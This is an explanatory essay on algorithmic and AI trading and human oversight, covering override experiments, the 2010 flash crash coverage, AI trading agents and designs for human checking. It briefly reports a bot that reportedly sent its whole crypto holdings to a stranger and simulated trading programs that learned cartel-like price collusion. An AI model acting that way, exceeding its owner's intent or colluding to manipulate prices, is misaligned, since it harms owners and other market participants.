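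In the group that only received advice, the effect of a bad week was much smaller and not statistically significant. People may feel more regret when an algorithm has invested for them, but the two estimates are too imprecise to show that the groups differed. Lambrecht and colleagues also had not planned this analysis in advance. A real crash would also differ from the study's bad weeks because it can last for months, comes with alarming news, and affects savings that people need.

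### Overriding a system that works

About a third of the people in the default group who visited the website went there to change the algorithm's choice. One emailed the researchers to say they would overrule the bot "unless it changes its tune," because the fourth asset was clearly the best. This was wrong. The fourth asset beat each of the others in two weeks out of three, but a mixture was better, and seeing that required some arithmetic.

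Real investors seem to make similar mistakes when they steer an AI. Swedroe's *AI Meets DIY* summarises a 2026 study by Moss, Wegner and Zechman of 3,141 conversations between investors and an AI tool at an American investment adviser. The tool, built on ChatGPT models, recommended 4,535 portfolios between February and June 2024, and investors bought about 10% of them.

Portfolios returned less relative to their risk when investors intervened more. Over two quarters, the Sharpe ratio was 2.1% lower for each additional message and 9.5% lower when the investor named a particular share. The last portfolio in a long conversation did worse than the first. Investors had steered the AI towards fewer shares and towards shares that had recently risen. They also tended to buy the riskier recommendations and ignore the others.

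These portfolios all covered much the same few months of 2024, so the study is weaker evidence about returns than a sample of 4,535 would normally provide. Its finding that intervention increased risk is firmer, because a few months of daily prices give a far better estimate of a portfolio's volatility than of its average return. But some investors may have sent more messages because they wanted more risk than the tool first offered, and judging them by the Sharpe ratio would treat that choice as a failure.

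Letting people override a good system can still be worthwhile if it persuades them to use it. In a 2018 paper, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its output, even slightly. An investor might therefore lose less by making small changes to a system's output than by abandoning the system.

### Markets with human and robot traders

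When people and programs trade with each other, the people learn from prices that the programs helped to set. IBM researchers ran the first experiments on this kind of trading in 2001. *Adaptive-Aggressive Traders Don't Dominate* (2019) recounts that two kinds of trading robot consistently beat the humans by wide margins in six sessions.

In those experiments, the researchers controlled the robots. *Humans in charge of trading robots*, a 2024 study by Asparouhova, Bossaerts and colleagues in the *Review of Finance*, let participants decide when to use them. Groups of eight or nine students traded one share over 15 short periods. The share paid a random dividend averaging 50 cents after each period and was worthless at the end, so its true value began at $7.50 and fell by 50 cents a period. Everyone had the information to work this out, but prices in such experiments still tend to rise well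 above true value and then collapse.

A "maker" robot kept an offer to buy or sell open at a price the participant had chosen, while a "taker" robot waited for someone else to offer a good enough price. Participants could also trade by hand. In some sessions they could stop a robot at any time, in others it ran until the end of the period, and in a third set they also paid a penalty if they did not launch one quickly. Four other sessions had no robots.

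Asparouhova and colleagues expected robots to keep prices closer to true value, because people would have to think about a sensible price before launching one. This did not happen:

| Sessions | Average gap between price and true value |
|---|---|
| No robots | 179 cents |
| Robots that people could stop | 172 cents |
| Robots that people could not stop | 209 cents |
| Robots with a penalty for not using them | 161 cents |

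None of the differences was statistically significant. With robots, the gap between the best offers to buy and sell was wider until about the tenth period, which made trading more expensive. Sudden jumps and crashes were significantly more common only where people faced the penalty. In the first session with robots that people could stop, participants launched 35 of them in the first period, although only about five were running at any moment. Prices swung widely as people stopped one robot and started another.

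Participants' profits in one period had no detectable effect on whether they used a robot in the next. Those who had used one were 69 percentage points more likely to use one again, after allowing for other factors. The estimates rule out a large response to profit, so habit or a fixed opinion of robots seems to have mattered more than results. However, the researchers calculated profit from all of a person's trades, including those made by hand, and measured it against the share's true value. Someone who bought at an inflated price and expected to sell for even more would therefore have been recorded as losing money without feeling that she was.

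Total earnings depended only on the dividends, so robots could change who earned the money but not the average earnings. People who launched more robots tended to earn more, but those who left a larger share of their trading to robots tended to earn less. Asparouhova and colleagues conclude that robots helped people who also traded by hand. They acknowledge that the same skill may explain both good manual trading and good timing with robots. Their model accounts for only about 9% of the differences in earnings.

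Other experiments suggest that robots often gain at people's expense. Angerer, Neugebauer and Shachat (2023), in *Arbitrage bots in experimental asset markets*, added robots that profited from price differences between two related assets. The robots brought the two prices closer together, but their gains reduced the human traders' earnings. Only a robot that kept offers open to other traders also moved prices closer to the assets' true value.

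A 2026 study in the *Journal of Economic Behavior & Organization* added an autonomous AI trader to markets of human traders. According to Waqar, a market analyst at the broker amana, the AI earned the most in most sessions, the human participants became poorer, and prices did not become significantly more accurate. Her brief account gives no amounts and does not describe how people reacted to losing. But the results from the IBM experiments and the arbitrage robots were similar, so a person who loses money in such a market may be trading no worse than before, but against a better opponent.

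### AI agents with short records

Many individual investors are now running such experiments on themselves. The Los Angeles Times' *AI day traders seemed like the future. Then the losses started* (2026) describes Jake Nesler, a software engineer who taught Anthropic's Claude model his approach to trading and gave it $100,000 of pretend money. In its first week, the agent avoided an estimated $10,000 loss by not buying Nvidia shares after a surge, but it lost money on a series of other trades. It also kept choosing large, stable companies, and Nesler repeatedly overrode it to make it take more risk.

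After these changes, the agent gained about 7% in 30 days, while the S&P 500 gained about 4.5%. If luck alone typically moved the agent's monthly return five percentage points away from the index, an agent with no skill would do at least this well about three months in ten. The riskier trades also make the comparison less fair, because riskier shares tend to rise more when the market rises.

Public contests between AI models have been shorter still. The Bloomberg report *AI bots auditioning for Wall Street trading are mostly losing money*, published in Business Standard, describes four two-week contests in which eight leading models each started with $10,000 to trade American technology shares. Together they lost about a third of the money, and only six of the 32 results were profitable. One model made 158 trades and another made 1,418 with the same instructions.

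Two weeks of trading show little about any model's skill, and the 32 results are not independent because the models traded similar shares at the same time. The number of trades is more informative, because each trade costs money and a model that makes 1,418 in a fortnight needs very good judgement just to break even. Picking the winner would be a poor way to choose a model. If eight models each had an even chance of making a profit, and their results were unrelated, at least one would make a profit in more than 99% of contests.

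### When operators stop and restart a system

An operator can stop a program because it is losing money or because it is malfunctioning. The quantitative trader E.P. Chan, whom Asparouhova and colleagues quote, considers it "seldom a good idea to manually override a model," however dangerous the market looks. That is sensible advice about losses, since a sound strategy has many bad months, but it is bad advice when a program is sending millions of unintended orders, as Knight Capital's did in 2012.

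Operators often can't tell an ordinary loss from a malfunction in time, so a firm may stop trading once losses reach a set limit. With the returns and volatility used earlier, a limit of 10% of the starting money would stop the bad program within a year about 64% of the time, and the sound one about 37% of the time. A tighter limit would stop more programs of both kinds. The limit may still be worthwhile because it also caps the damage from an unnoticed fault.

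In the *Review of Finance* experiment, people who could stop their robots often did so. Each period averaged 11.2 launches and 9.4 halts, but only about one switch to a different robot. People also tended to stop more robots after prices had moved further from true value, though the evidence is weak. The participants were students risking small sums for a few minutes, and they may be quicker to experiment than a trading desk that would have to explain the interruption to clients.

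Before restarting a program that malfunctioned, the operator has to find the cause, which tests and records can usually reveal. After a run of losses, there may be nothing to fix. Once the program is off, she also stops getting evidence about how well it works, unless she keeps recording the trades it would have made. She could therefore leave a sound program off for good because of bad luck, while a bad one that has been lucky keeps running.

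### Who takes the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that blame for a failure in an automated system often falls on the nearest person, even if that person had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's comparison, the human operator takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

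In the best documented trading failures, regulators held the firm responsible rather than the person nearest the failure. They fined Citigroup for weak controls after a trader's mistake in 2022, and the SEC penalised Knight Capital rather than the technician who missed a server. But a fine on a firm does not show whom its managers blamed. One can also object that some operators have real control. Citigroup's trader could have cancelled the basket at either of two warnings, and a theory that always excused the person nearest the failure would be one-sided too.

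Elish's argument better fits the AI agents that brokers now offer to individual investors. *What happens to your money if your AI trading agent makes a mistake* (2026), written by the comparison site Finder and published by K99.1FM, examines the terms of several platforms. Robinhood does not supervise the agents that customers connect, and customers assume all the risk of those agents' trades. The broker Public makes customers responsible for checking an agent's instructions before they activate it. The American scheme that protects brokerage customers covers assets missing when a broker fails, but not losses from a bad or unintended trade.

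Customers have some control, since they choose the agent and decide how much money to put in its account. Robinhood notifies them of each trade and can compare a customer's instruction with what the agent did. That comparison could show whether the agent misread the instruction, but under the terms the customer would bear the loss either way.

The same article opens with a bot called Lobstar Wilde, which an OpenAI employee built with $50,000 and told to "make no mistakes." On 22 February 2026, within three days of starting, it reportedly sent a stranger its entire cryptocurrency holdings instead of a small tip. The value of about $250,000 comes from the bot's own account, so it needs independent confirmation. If the report is right, the owner chose the bot's instructions and its access to the money but had no chance to stop the transfer.

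Some investors may delegate partly to avoid blame. Lambrecht and colleagues note that a tendency to shift blame helped explain why people in an experiment by Holzmeister and colleagues handed decisions to human and automated advisers. An investor can blame a human adviser in person and sometimes claim compensation. An investor who connects an AI agent under terms like Robinhood's can still blame the software, but she has already agreed to pay for its mistakes.

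## How news reports shape beliefs about automated and AI-driven market events

Few investors see the trading records that would show why a market fell. Most get their explanation from news reports, usually on the same day. That explanation can affect which systems they trust afterwards, since automation looks safer when a report blames a careless trader than when it blames an algorithm. Better evidence tends to come out months later, when fewer people are paying attention.

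### How a market move gets its cause

When prices drop suddenly, editors want an explanation within minutes. Reporters can check prices and the day's other news and phone traders, but most traders are guessing too, because an exchange doesn't reveal who is selling or why. If a trader passes on a rumour, a reporter may publish it with a phrase such as "sources say", and other outlets then repeat it. Readers who see the same explanation in several places may mistake the repetition for independent confirmation, as happened with the false tariff headline of April 2025.

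Press explanations can be weak even when no rumour is involved. *What Moves Stock Prices?* (Cutler, Poterba and Summers, 1989) listed the 50 largest daily moves in American share prices since 1946, with the reasons the New York Times gave for them. On most of those days, the news the press cited did not seem especially important.

In *What Triggers Stock Market Jumps?* (2021), Baker, Bloom, Davis and Sammon studied next-day newspaper accounts of thousands of large market moves in 16 countries. They found that markets were calmer after moves that had a clear explanation. The explanation may have reassured investors, or the events that are easiest to explain may also leave the least uncertainty.

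Reports about a trading failure differ in three ways that affect what readers conclude:

- who or what acted, such as a trader, an algorithm, "AI" or the firm;
- how certain the cause is;
- whether the report mentions the firm's controls.

Two reports can make different choices and both be accurate.

### The first-day story of a typing error

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, in what became known as the flash crash, American share prices fell by more than 5% in about five minutes and then recovered most of that loss almost as quickly. The Dow Jones index of 30 large companies was nearly 1,000 points down on the day at its lowest. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture briefly traded for one cent.

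The first reports blamed the market's sudden fall on the Greek debt crisis. Mother Jones (2010) objected that no special news about Greece had arrived at 2:30 p.m. and then disappeared a few minutes later. A typing error fitted the sudden fall and recovery better. CNBC, in a report reproduced by National Review, cited "multiple sources" for the claim that a trader had typed "b" for billion instead of "m" for million, "possibly" in a trade involving Procter & Gamble. CNBC named Citigroup as the firm that handled the trade, and added that the bank had no evidence of an error.

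Some outlets reported a trading error only as a possible cause of the sell-off. Glickel and Ventura (2010), writing for a New York news site, asked whether one "fat finger" had caused the panic, and InvestmentNews ran the headline *Trading error may have been real source of sell-off* (2010). Other outlets stated the error as fact. iTnews used the headline *Computer input error leads to massive Dow losses*, although the story's first sentence says only that the error "appears" to have been the cause. VentureBeat remarked on CNBC's many disclaimers, but began its own story by stating that someone had mistyped an order. The Australian site Crikey blamed a "stupid" trader for wiping out about $1 trillion, then reported that the New York Stock Exchange blamed computerised trading.

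The reports also disagreed about what the trader had typed. VentureBeat said someone had tried to sell several billion Procter & Gamble shares, which was close to impossible because the company had fewer than three billion shares in total. IEEE Spectrum's *Man The Hatches!! New York Stock Market Trading Goes Haywire* reported a rumour that the order was for $16 billion of futures linked to the S&P 500 index, instead of $16 million.

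Procter & Gamble probably became part of the story because its share price fell by about 37%, which anyone watching a screen could see. Five days later, Mary Schapiro, who chaired the SEC, told Congress that there seemed to have been no unusual trading in the shares beforehand that could have triggered the wider fall. She also said that reviews by regulators, exchanges and trading firms had not found a typing error (Schapiro, 2010, *Testimony Concerning the Severe Market Disruption on May 6, 2010*). She did not definitively rule one out, and she declined to name a single cause.

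The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets, took the same position a week later. Their *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) reported no evidence of a typing error, hacking or terrorism. But almost six years later, WatersTechnology's *(Still) Deconstructing the Flash Crash* (2016) still listed "fat fingers", meaning typing errors, among the causes people named.

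### The 2010 report on an automated sell order

The regulators' staff published their main report on 30 September 2010, almost five months after the crash. It described a market in which traders were nervous and buyers were already scarce. At 2:32 p.m., a large investor began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts (S&P 500 futures), worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its portfolio against a fall.

The investor used an algorithm that aimed to sell contracts equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. This rule depends on the assumption that heavy trading means plenty of buyers. If 10,000 contracts change hands in one minute, the algorithm sells 900 in the next. If fast-trading firms then pass the same contracts back and forth and volume rises to 50,000, the algorithm sells 4,500, even though no new buyers want to hold them.

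During the flash crash, high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within seconds or less, first bought about 3,300 contracts and then sold about 2,000 of them in four minutes, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. Just before the price reached its low, they traded more than 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The exchange's software then paused trading for five seconds, and the price began to recover.

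Journalists reduced this chain of events to a simpler cause. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) attributes the crash to a program. Mother Jones (2010) said in October that a large sell order had caused it. FOW's headline mentions both the order and the bad day. Even a regulator, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010), struggled to keep the explanation balanced. He wrote in *Crash Cart* that there was "no one culprit", but that the markets "went into shock" when one firm used an algorithm to sell.

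The algorithm followed its instructions, so blaming the program overlooks the decision by someone at the investment firm to use instructions that ignored price and time. The regulators did not name the firm, but the press identified it as Waddell & Reed, a fund manager in Kansas. The title page of the CFTC and SEC's *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings* (2010) includes a statement that the two commissions had expressed no view on their staff's conclusions. Headlines that attributed the findings to "regulators" omitted this caveat.

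Waddell & Reed had already argued that its order was too small to disrupt the market. In a statement quoted in FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*, the firm said its trades made up about 1% of the day's 5.7 million contracts. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where the contracts trade, added that the firm accounted for less than 5% of sales during the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall, and sold more than half its contracts while prices were rising again.

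These percentages probably understate the order's effect, because much of the other volume came from firms buying and reselling the same contracts, while every contract Waddell & Reed sold needed a buyer willing to keep it. Still, according to the exchange's figures, fewer than 37,500 of the 75,000 contracts could have contributed to the fall, so it is an exaggeration to say that a $4.1 billion order caused the crash.

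### The 2015 charges against Navinder Sarao

In April 2015, British police arrested Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader who worked from his home in west London, at the request of the US Department of Justice. American authorities accused him of spoofing, which means misleading other traders about supply or demand by placing orders one intends to cancel.

According to the complaint described by the CFTC (2015), Sarao modified ordinary trading software to place four to six very large sell orders at once. The software moved the orders whenever the price moved, so that other traders could see them but were unlikely to fill them. On 6 May 2010, he allegedly ran it for more than two hours before the crash, with close to $200 million of orders.

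The CFTC alleged only that Sarao's orders contributed to an imbalance between buy and sell orders, and that this imbalance contributed to the market conditions that led to the crash. HuffPost's *Lessons From the "Flash Crash" Regulatory Fiasco* (2015) quotes a Reuters report in which the agency's head of enforcement called the imbalance "one of the conditions".

The headline of Reuters' *U.K. trader charged with role in sparking the 2010 ‘flash crash’* (2015) keeps some of this caution. That September, a photo caption from Spokane Public Radio (2015) said the alleged manipulation "contributed to" the crash, while the opening sentence on the same page made a stronger claim, reporting prosecutors as saying it "triggered" the crash. A reader could easily have concluded that the authorities had replaced one culprit with another. *Authorities Offer Revisionism About Flash Crash* (2015), a comment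 published by CAIA, an association of investment professionals, asked whether the culprit hadn't been Waddell & Reed.

Sarao pleaded guilty in November 2016 to one count of wire fraud and one of spoofing, according to the Department of Justice. The plea established that he had manipulated the market, but not that he had caused the crash.

### The academic dispute

Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) concluded in *The Flash Crash* that Sarao's orders were "highly unlikely" to have caused the crash. Earlier academic studies had mostly used completed trades, which leave out cancelled orders like his. Aldrich and his co-authors reconstructed the visible orders for E-mini contracts, millisecond by millisecond. They confirmed that sell orders far from the current price had built up in the hour before the crash, which is consistent with the charges against him. They also tested, on several days,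 whether imbalances between buy and sell orders far from the current price predicted later price changes. They found little or no relationship, and any effect they did detect was tiny.

Experts working for the government had concluded the opposite, that large imbalances of this kind significantly affect prices. Aldrich and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out one way Sarao's orders could have had such an effect. If some trading programs were tracking orders far from the market price, his could have caused them to stop trading, and outsiders can't inspect those programs to check.

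They prefer the 2010 report's explanation, that a large order was executed disruptively in an unsettled market. They built a simulation in which these conditions could produce a flash crash. This makes the explanation plausible but doesn't prove it, since other models could produce the same fall.

The researchers also found a possible cause that neither official account had emphasised. Reports of some trades in a fund that follows the S&P 500 began arriving late at about the time the crash started. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the data feed began to mark the trades as late, and prices started to recover immediately afterwards. The delay may have led traders to withdraw because they no longer trusted the prices on their screens, or the frantic trading may have caused the delay. They called this finding preliminary.

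They had concluded it was "highly unlikely" that Sarao caused the crash, but Fortune (2016) reported that he probably didn't, "and couldn't". The same loss of doubt had occurred in 2010, though this time the report was correcting an earlier story.

Officials blamed both Sarao's orders and the large sell order, but neither was enough to cause a crash by itself. The CFTC alleged that Sarao used his software on more than 400 trading days, yet there was only one crash like that of 6 May. The regulators' preliminary findings also said that the large seller and others had carried out hedges of similar size before. On the available evidence, the large order in a fragile market best explains the timing, Sarao's orders were at most a minor contributor, and only anonymous rumour ever supported the claim of a typing error.

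### Fat fingers, glitches and missing controls

A Citigroup trader really did make a typing error in May 2022. The causes of the bank's unintended sales, that error and the lack of a hard block, are much less disputed, but news reports and regulators emphasized them differently.

The full headline of City AM's *Millions or billions?* says Citi was fined after a "trader gets mixed up". The article reports the FCA's criticisms of poor design and ineffective monitoring, and quotes the bank, which attributed the matter to "an individual error" that it corrected within minutes. The FCA's own announcement has a headline about failures in the firm's systems and controls, and doesn't mention the trader until the third paragraph.

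Coverage of Knight Capital followed a similar pattern, but focused on a machine instead of a trader. Associated Press' *Knight Capital will pay $12M for trading glitch* (2013) reports the SEC's view that the firm lacked adequate safeguards, but the headline calls the problem a "glitch". That word suggests bad luck rather than something managers could have fixed.

| Report | Who or what acted, in the headline | Certainty about the cause | The firm's controls |
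|---|---|---|---|
| iTnews, on the 2010 crash | An input error | Fact in the headline, doubtful in the text | Not in the headline |
| CNNMoney, on the 2010 crash | A trading program | Fact | Not in the headline |
| Reuters, on the Sarao charges | A trader | A "role in sparking" the crash | Not in the headline |
| Associated Press, on Knight | A glitch | Fact | In the article |
| City AM, on Citigroup | A trader | Fact | In the article |
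| FCA, on Citigroup | The firm | Fact | In the headline |

This selection is too small to show how the press as a whole covers such events. Regulators also have a reason to emphasise controls, because they fine firms for breaking rules and no rule can prevent every slip. But someone who reads only that a trader got mixed up may conclude that the bank needs more careful traders, or more automation. They would not learn that the same mistake could have cost almost nothing if the missing block had been in place.

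### Market falls blamed on AI

Many recent reports of an "AI sell-off" are about news concerning AI companies, not trades placed by AI.

On 27 January 2025, Nvidia, whose chips train most leading AI models, lost 17% of its market value, or nearly $600 billion. That day, the main news agencies all attributed the fall to DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose new model seemed to rival American ones while needing far less computing power. Their agreement adds little support for this explanation, since reporters at different agencies see the same prices and call many of the same analysts. The pattern of losses is better evidence, because shares in chipmakers and in companies that hoped to sell electricity to data centres fell sharply, while the Dow, most of whose members depend less on AI, rose slightly.

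The timing fits less well, because DeepSeek had released the model a week earlier. Its app had since become the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store, which may have drawn investors' attention. The evidence supports the view that investors were worried about DeepSeek, but it doesn't explain why they all sold on that Monday.

On 3 February 2026, shares in software and legal-information companies fell after Anthropic released tools that let its Claude model do legal and other office work. Thomson Reuters and RELX, which sell legal databases, each lost more than a tenth of their value. Again, the companies that fell were those the news threatened. Anthropic's announcement probably explains only part of the decline, because it had released the tools a few days before and software shares had already been falling for weeks. Reuters, one of the agencies that covered the story, belongs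 to Thomson Reuters.

Neither fall is evidence that automated trading is dangerous. Programs executed many of the trades, as they do every day, but investors had a reason to sell. Prices also behaved differently from those in the 2010 crash, when most of the sudden drop was reversed within 20 minutes. More than half of Nvidia's loss remained at the end of the next day. To show that AI trading had caused a fall, investigators would need order records that link the selling to particular programs.

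Reports can also suggest an AI-driven event where none has happened. In October 2026, pressetext ran a story headlined *Künstliche Intelligenz kann Märkte erschüttern* ("Artificial intelligence can shake markets"), with a line below about bots that deliberately agree to manipulate prices. The story was about a warning from finance researchers at the Wharton School and in Hong Kong. The word "agree" may well be too strong, because in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), Dou, Goldstein and Ji simulated trading programs that learned to behave like a cartel without any agreement, communication or intent.

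### Wording that makes machines the actor

Experiments suggest that this kind of wording can change what people expect and whom they hold responsible. The one closest to finance, *Metaphors and the Market* (Morris, Sheldon, Ames and Young, 2007), compared commentary that described prices as if they had intentions, such as an index "climbing", with commentary that described them as objects, such as an index "dropping off a cliff". People who read the first kind were more likely to expect the trend to continue. The study did not test descriptions of trading software.

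Research on blame comes from other fields. In *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (2020), Epstein, Levine, Rand and Rahwan found that people held the human artist less responsible for a picture when the text described the AI as an agent rather than a tool. If the same is true of trading, readers might hold the person who set up an algorithm less responsible when they read that "the algorithm sold".

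Giving a machine human features can also increase trust in it. In *The Mind in the Machine*, Waytz, Heafner and Epley (2014) put people in a driving simulator with a self-driving car. Those whose car had a name, a gender and a voice trusted it more, and blamed it less for a crash that another driver caused. However, a name and a voice are much stronger cues than a verb in a headline, and the participants used the car themselves rather than reading about it.

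None of these experiments gave investors a report of a trading failure and varied whether a trader, an algorithm or the firm was the subject of the sentence. It is therefore a reasonable guess that such wording affects blame, or willingness to use automated trading. This would be simple to test, since several different headlines about a case like Citigroup's would be accurate.

### Labels on AI-written news

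In June 2026, New York's legislature passed a bill that would require publishers to disclose when AI has substantially written an article, with fines of up to $5,000. Straight Arrow reports that two days after a senator introduced the bill, an apparently AI-written article announced that the law was already in force. In a Gallup survey cited in the same report, more than a third of respondents said such a disclosure would reduce their trust in the information, and 7% said it would increase their trust.

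People's responses to AI labels may differ from what they say about them. In *People Are Skeptical of Headlines Labeled as AI-Generated*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) tested how 4,976 people in the United States and Britain responded. Labelling headlines as AI-generated made them seem less accurate, but the effect was only a third as large as that of labelling them false. The AI label lowered belief in both true and false headlines, whether a person or AI had written them. Readers assumed the label meant AI had done all the work without supervision.

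A label with this effect would make investors less likely to act on any summary, true or false, without helping them tell which is which. It would therefore reduce overreliance but increase underreliance. A representative of New York's newspaper publishers made a similar objection to the bill, telling Straight Arrow that an accurate story would carry a label suggesting it lacked credibility.

Labels may have even less effect on how persuasive an argument is. In an experiment by Gallegos and colleagues, *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read AI-written messages about public policies. Nearly all of those told that AI or a human expert had written the message believed the label, but it did not significantly change how much the message shifted their views. A headline gives readers little to judge except its source, while a longer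 message also gives them reasons. Explanations of price moves contain reasons too, so a label may not make them much less persuasive.

The closest evidence on investors comes from Stradi and Verdickt, who found that people shifted their beliefs less towards a forecast of share returns when they learned that analysts had used AI. Their experiment tested forecasts, which are single numbers from a named source, and did not test AI labels on news stories or on explanations of why a price had moved.

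## What makes human checking work better

Some remedies work better than labelling output as AI-generated. They make checking quicker or more likely to catch an error, or they limit the loss when someone misses one. Most experiments on these remedies come from medicine, aviation and online tasks. The best evidence from trading comes from a few accidents.

### Limits that nobody can override

A hard block works even when nobody is paying attention, but how much it protects depends on where the firm sets the limit. Citigroup's New York desk used a $4 billion limit, so a trader who meant to sell $58 million of shares could still have sold $3.9 billion by mistake. A separate limit for each desk, set slightly above its largest legitimate order of recent years, would catch smaller errors. Firms also need limits on single orders, on baskets and on total sales over a few minutes, because one mistake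 can spread across hundreds of orders.

The main drawback of a hard block is that it sometimes stops a good order, perhaps in a falling market when delay is expensive. Someone has to be able to raise the limit quickly, but if the trader can do so alone, the hard block becomes a soft one. Individual investors can get similar protection by giving an AI agent an account that holds only what they can afford to lose. Hard blocks can't protect readers of automated commentary, because no numerical limit separates a true explanation of a price fall from a false one.

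### Fewer alerts, in a useful order

Software can group alerts that have the same cause and put the most important ones first. The Citigroup trader would have had one line to read instead of 711 if the pop-up had compared the whole basket with the desk's usual trading.

A good ranking of alerts uses the possible loss as well as the chance that each alert is right. An alert with a 50% chance of identifying a $2,000 error has an expected value of $1,000. One with a 2% chance of identifying a $10 million error has an expected value of $200,000, but software that sorts by probability alone would rank it lower.

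Hospitals provide some evidence that ranking alerts by severity helps. *Tiering Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates* (Paterno and colleagues, 2009) compared two American hospitals whose software warned doctors about dangerous drug combinations. One hospital displayed alerts differently according to their severity, and the other displayed them all the same way. Doctors accepted 29% of moderately severe alerts at the first hospital and 10% at the second. For the most severe alerts, the figures were 100% and 34%, but the first hospital did not let doctors continue until they had removed one of the drugs, so that difference is better evidence for hard blocks than for ranking. The hospitals may also have differed in other ways.

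When a firm sends fewer alerts, some of those it withholds would have been right, as with the filter that hid most of the alerts from Citigroup's second monitoring team. The firm can estimate how many by having someone review a random sample of withheld alerts each week.

### An answer before the advice

If people have to give their own answer before they see the software's, they look at the evidence at least once and notice when the answers differ. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this and two other designs with 199 people who chose ingredient swaps to reduce the carbohydrates in a meal. Some had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some had to click to see it. Taken together, the three designs led people to accept fewer wrong suggestions than when a suggestion and its explanation appeared immediately.

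However, participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, so a broker that competes on convenience has little reason to adopt them. Answering first also takes time, and it gives people a view to defend, which could increase underreliance among overconfident investors, like some of those in the Korean pension experiment.

Software can do the comparison for orders. A trader could enter the intended dollar value in a separate field, and the software could stop the order if the basket's value differed by more than, say, 10%. This takes a few seconds and would catch an amount typed into the wrong field. It would not catch a misread client request, because the trader would enter the same wrong amount twice. Taking the second figure directly from the client's message would catch that error too.

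### Pauses and second approvers

A forced pause removes the advantage of clicking quickly, so it should mainly help people who would otherwise act without looking at the evidence. Buçinca's experiment included waiting as one of its designs. However, people can spend the pause looking at another screen. When prices are moving fast, the delay may cost more than the errors it prevents, as the cost-of-checking rule implies.

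A second approver can catch errors the first one misses, but helps less when the two checks aren't independent. If two people each catch 60% of errors independently, together they catch 84%. If the second person accepts the first person's approval without checking half the time, the figure drops to 72%. If both trust the software for the same reason, the second person may add almost nothing.

*Automation Bias and Errors* (Skitka, Mosier, Burdick and Rosenblatt, 2000) describes an experiment with simulated flights. Two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to miss events that the automated aid did not announce and to follow its wrong instructions. The crew members shared an aid and instruments, so they had little independent information.

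Having two approvers should work better if each checks something different. At Citigroup, one person could have checked the shares and another the amount the client had requested. Hiding the first person's decision until the second has decided also helps. Either way, the firm pays for two people's time, and each may check less carefully because they expect the other to notice a problem.

### Links and displayed confidence

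A link makes a claim easier to check, especially if it leads to the exact supporting sentence. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025), 308 people answered factual questions with a language model's help, and they relied less on its wrong answers when those came with sources.

Links help most with claims about what a document contains, such as the date in Bloomberg's faulty tariff summary. They help less when the source is also wrong, as with the false tanker report. When software attributes a price fall to a news story, a link can confirm that the story exists but not that it caused the fall. Readers may also trust a claim because it has a link, without opening the link.

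People can use confidence scores to decide what to check. A score is well calibrated if, for example, 80% of the claims with a score of 80% turn out to be true. If the lowest-scoring tenth of a newsroom's summaries contained half the errors, an editor could find up to half the errors by reading only that tenth.

In practice, the results have been mixed. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) found that confidence scores helped people trust an AI more when it was more likely to be right. This did not by itself improve their decisions, because someone who doubts an answer still needs to know a better one. Scores can also become less reliable without warning, as GPT-4 Turbo's did for its earnings forecasts, so a firm that displays them has to keep comparing them with what happened.

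### Planted errors and training

People find rare errors hard to spot. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people look for tools among other objects on a screen. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Airports deal with this partly by inserting images of fake weapons into X-rays of real bags, then telling screeners whether they caught them.

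A trading firm could plant wrong orders in the same way. If its software gets one order in 1,000 wrong, someone who approves 100 orders a day will see a real error about every ten days. One planted error a day would give her far more practice and let the firm measure how well she checks. If she catches 24 of 40 planted errors, her catch rate is about 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 45% to 75%.

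The main danger is that a planted order reaches the market, so the software must make that impossible. Planting errors also takes up time on busy days, and staff may learn to recognise the fakes. Because planted errors are more common than real ones, the measured catch rate may overstate how often staff catch real ones.

Training can improve checking without interfering with live trading. In a small experiment, *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey trained 24 people to run a simulated industrial process with an automated aid. Those who saw the aid fail during training later checked its advice more thoroughly. In the experiment with flight crews, training about automation bias reduced how often people followed wrong instructions, but not how often they missed events that the aid had failed to announce. Warnings about bias therefore seem less useful when there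 is no message to question. These experiments did not follow people for months, so regular practice may be needed to maintain any benefit.

### Why some explanations help and others mislead

Explanations may persuade people to accept a recommendation even when it is wrong, although they appeal to designers because they seem to help people judge each recommendation on its merits. *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) tested AI advice on judging the tone of reviews and answering law school entrance test questions. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was right. Kim and colleagues found the same with language models, although people relied less on wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves.

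*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) reports a more hopeful result. People had to find the exit of a maze with advice from a simulated AI, and some saw its proposed route highlighted. The highlighting reduced overreliance in hard mazes, because checking a route is much quicker than finding one. It made little difference in easy mazes, because people could solve those themselves.

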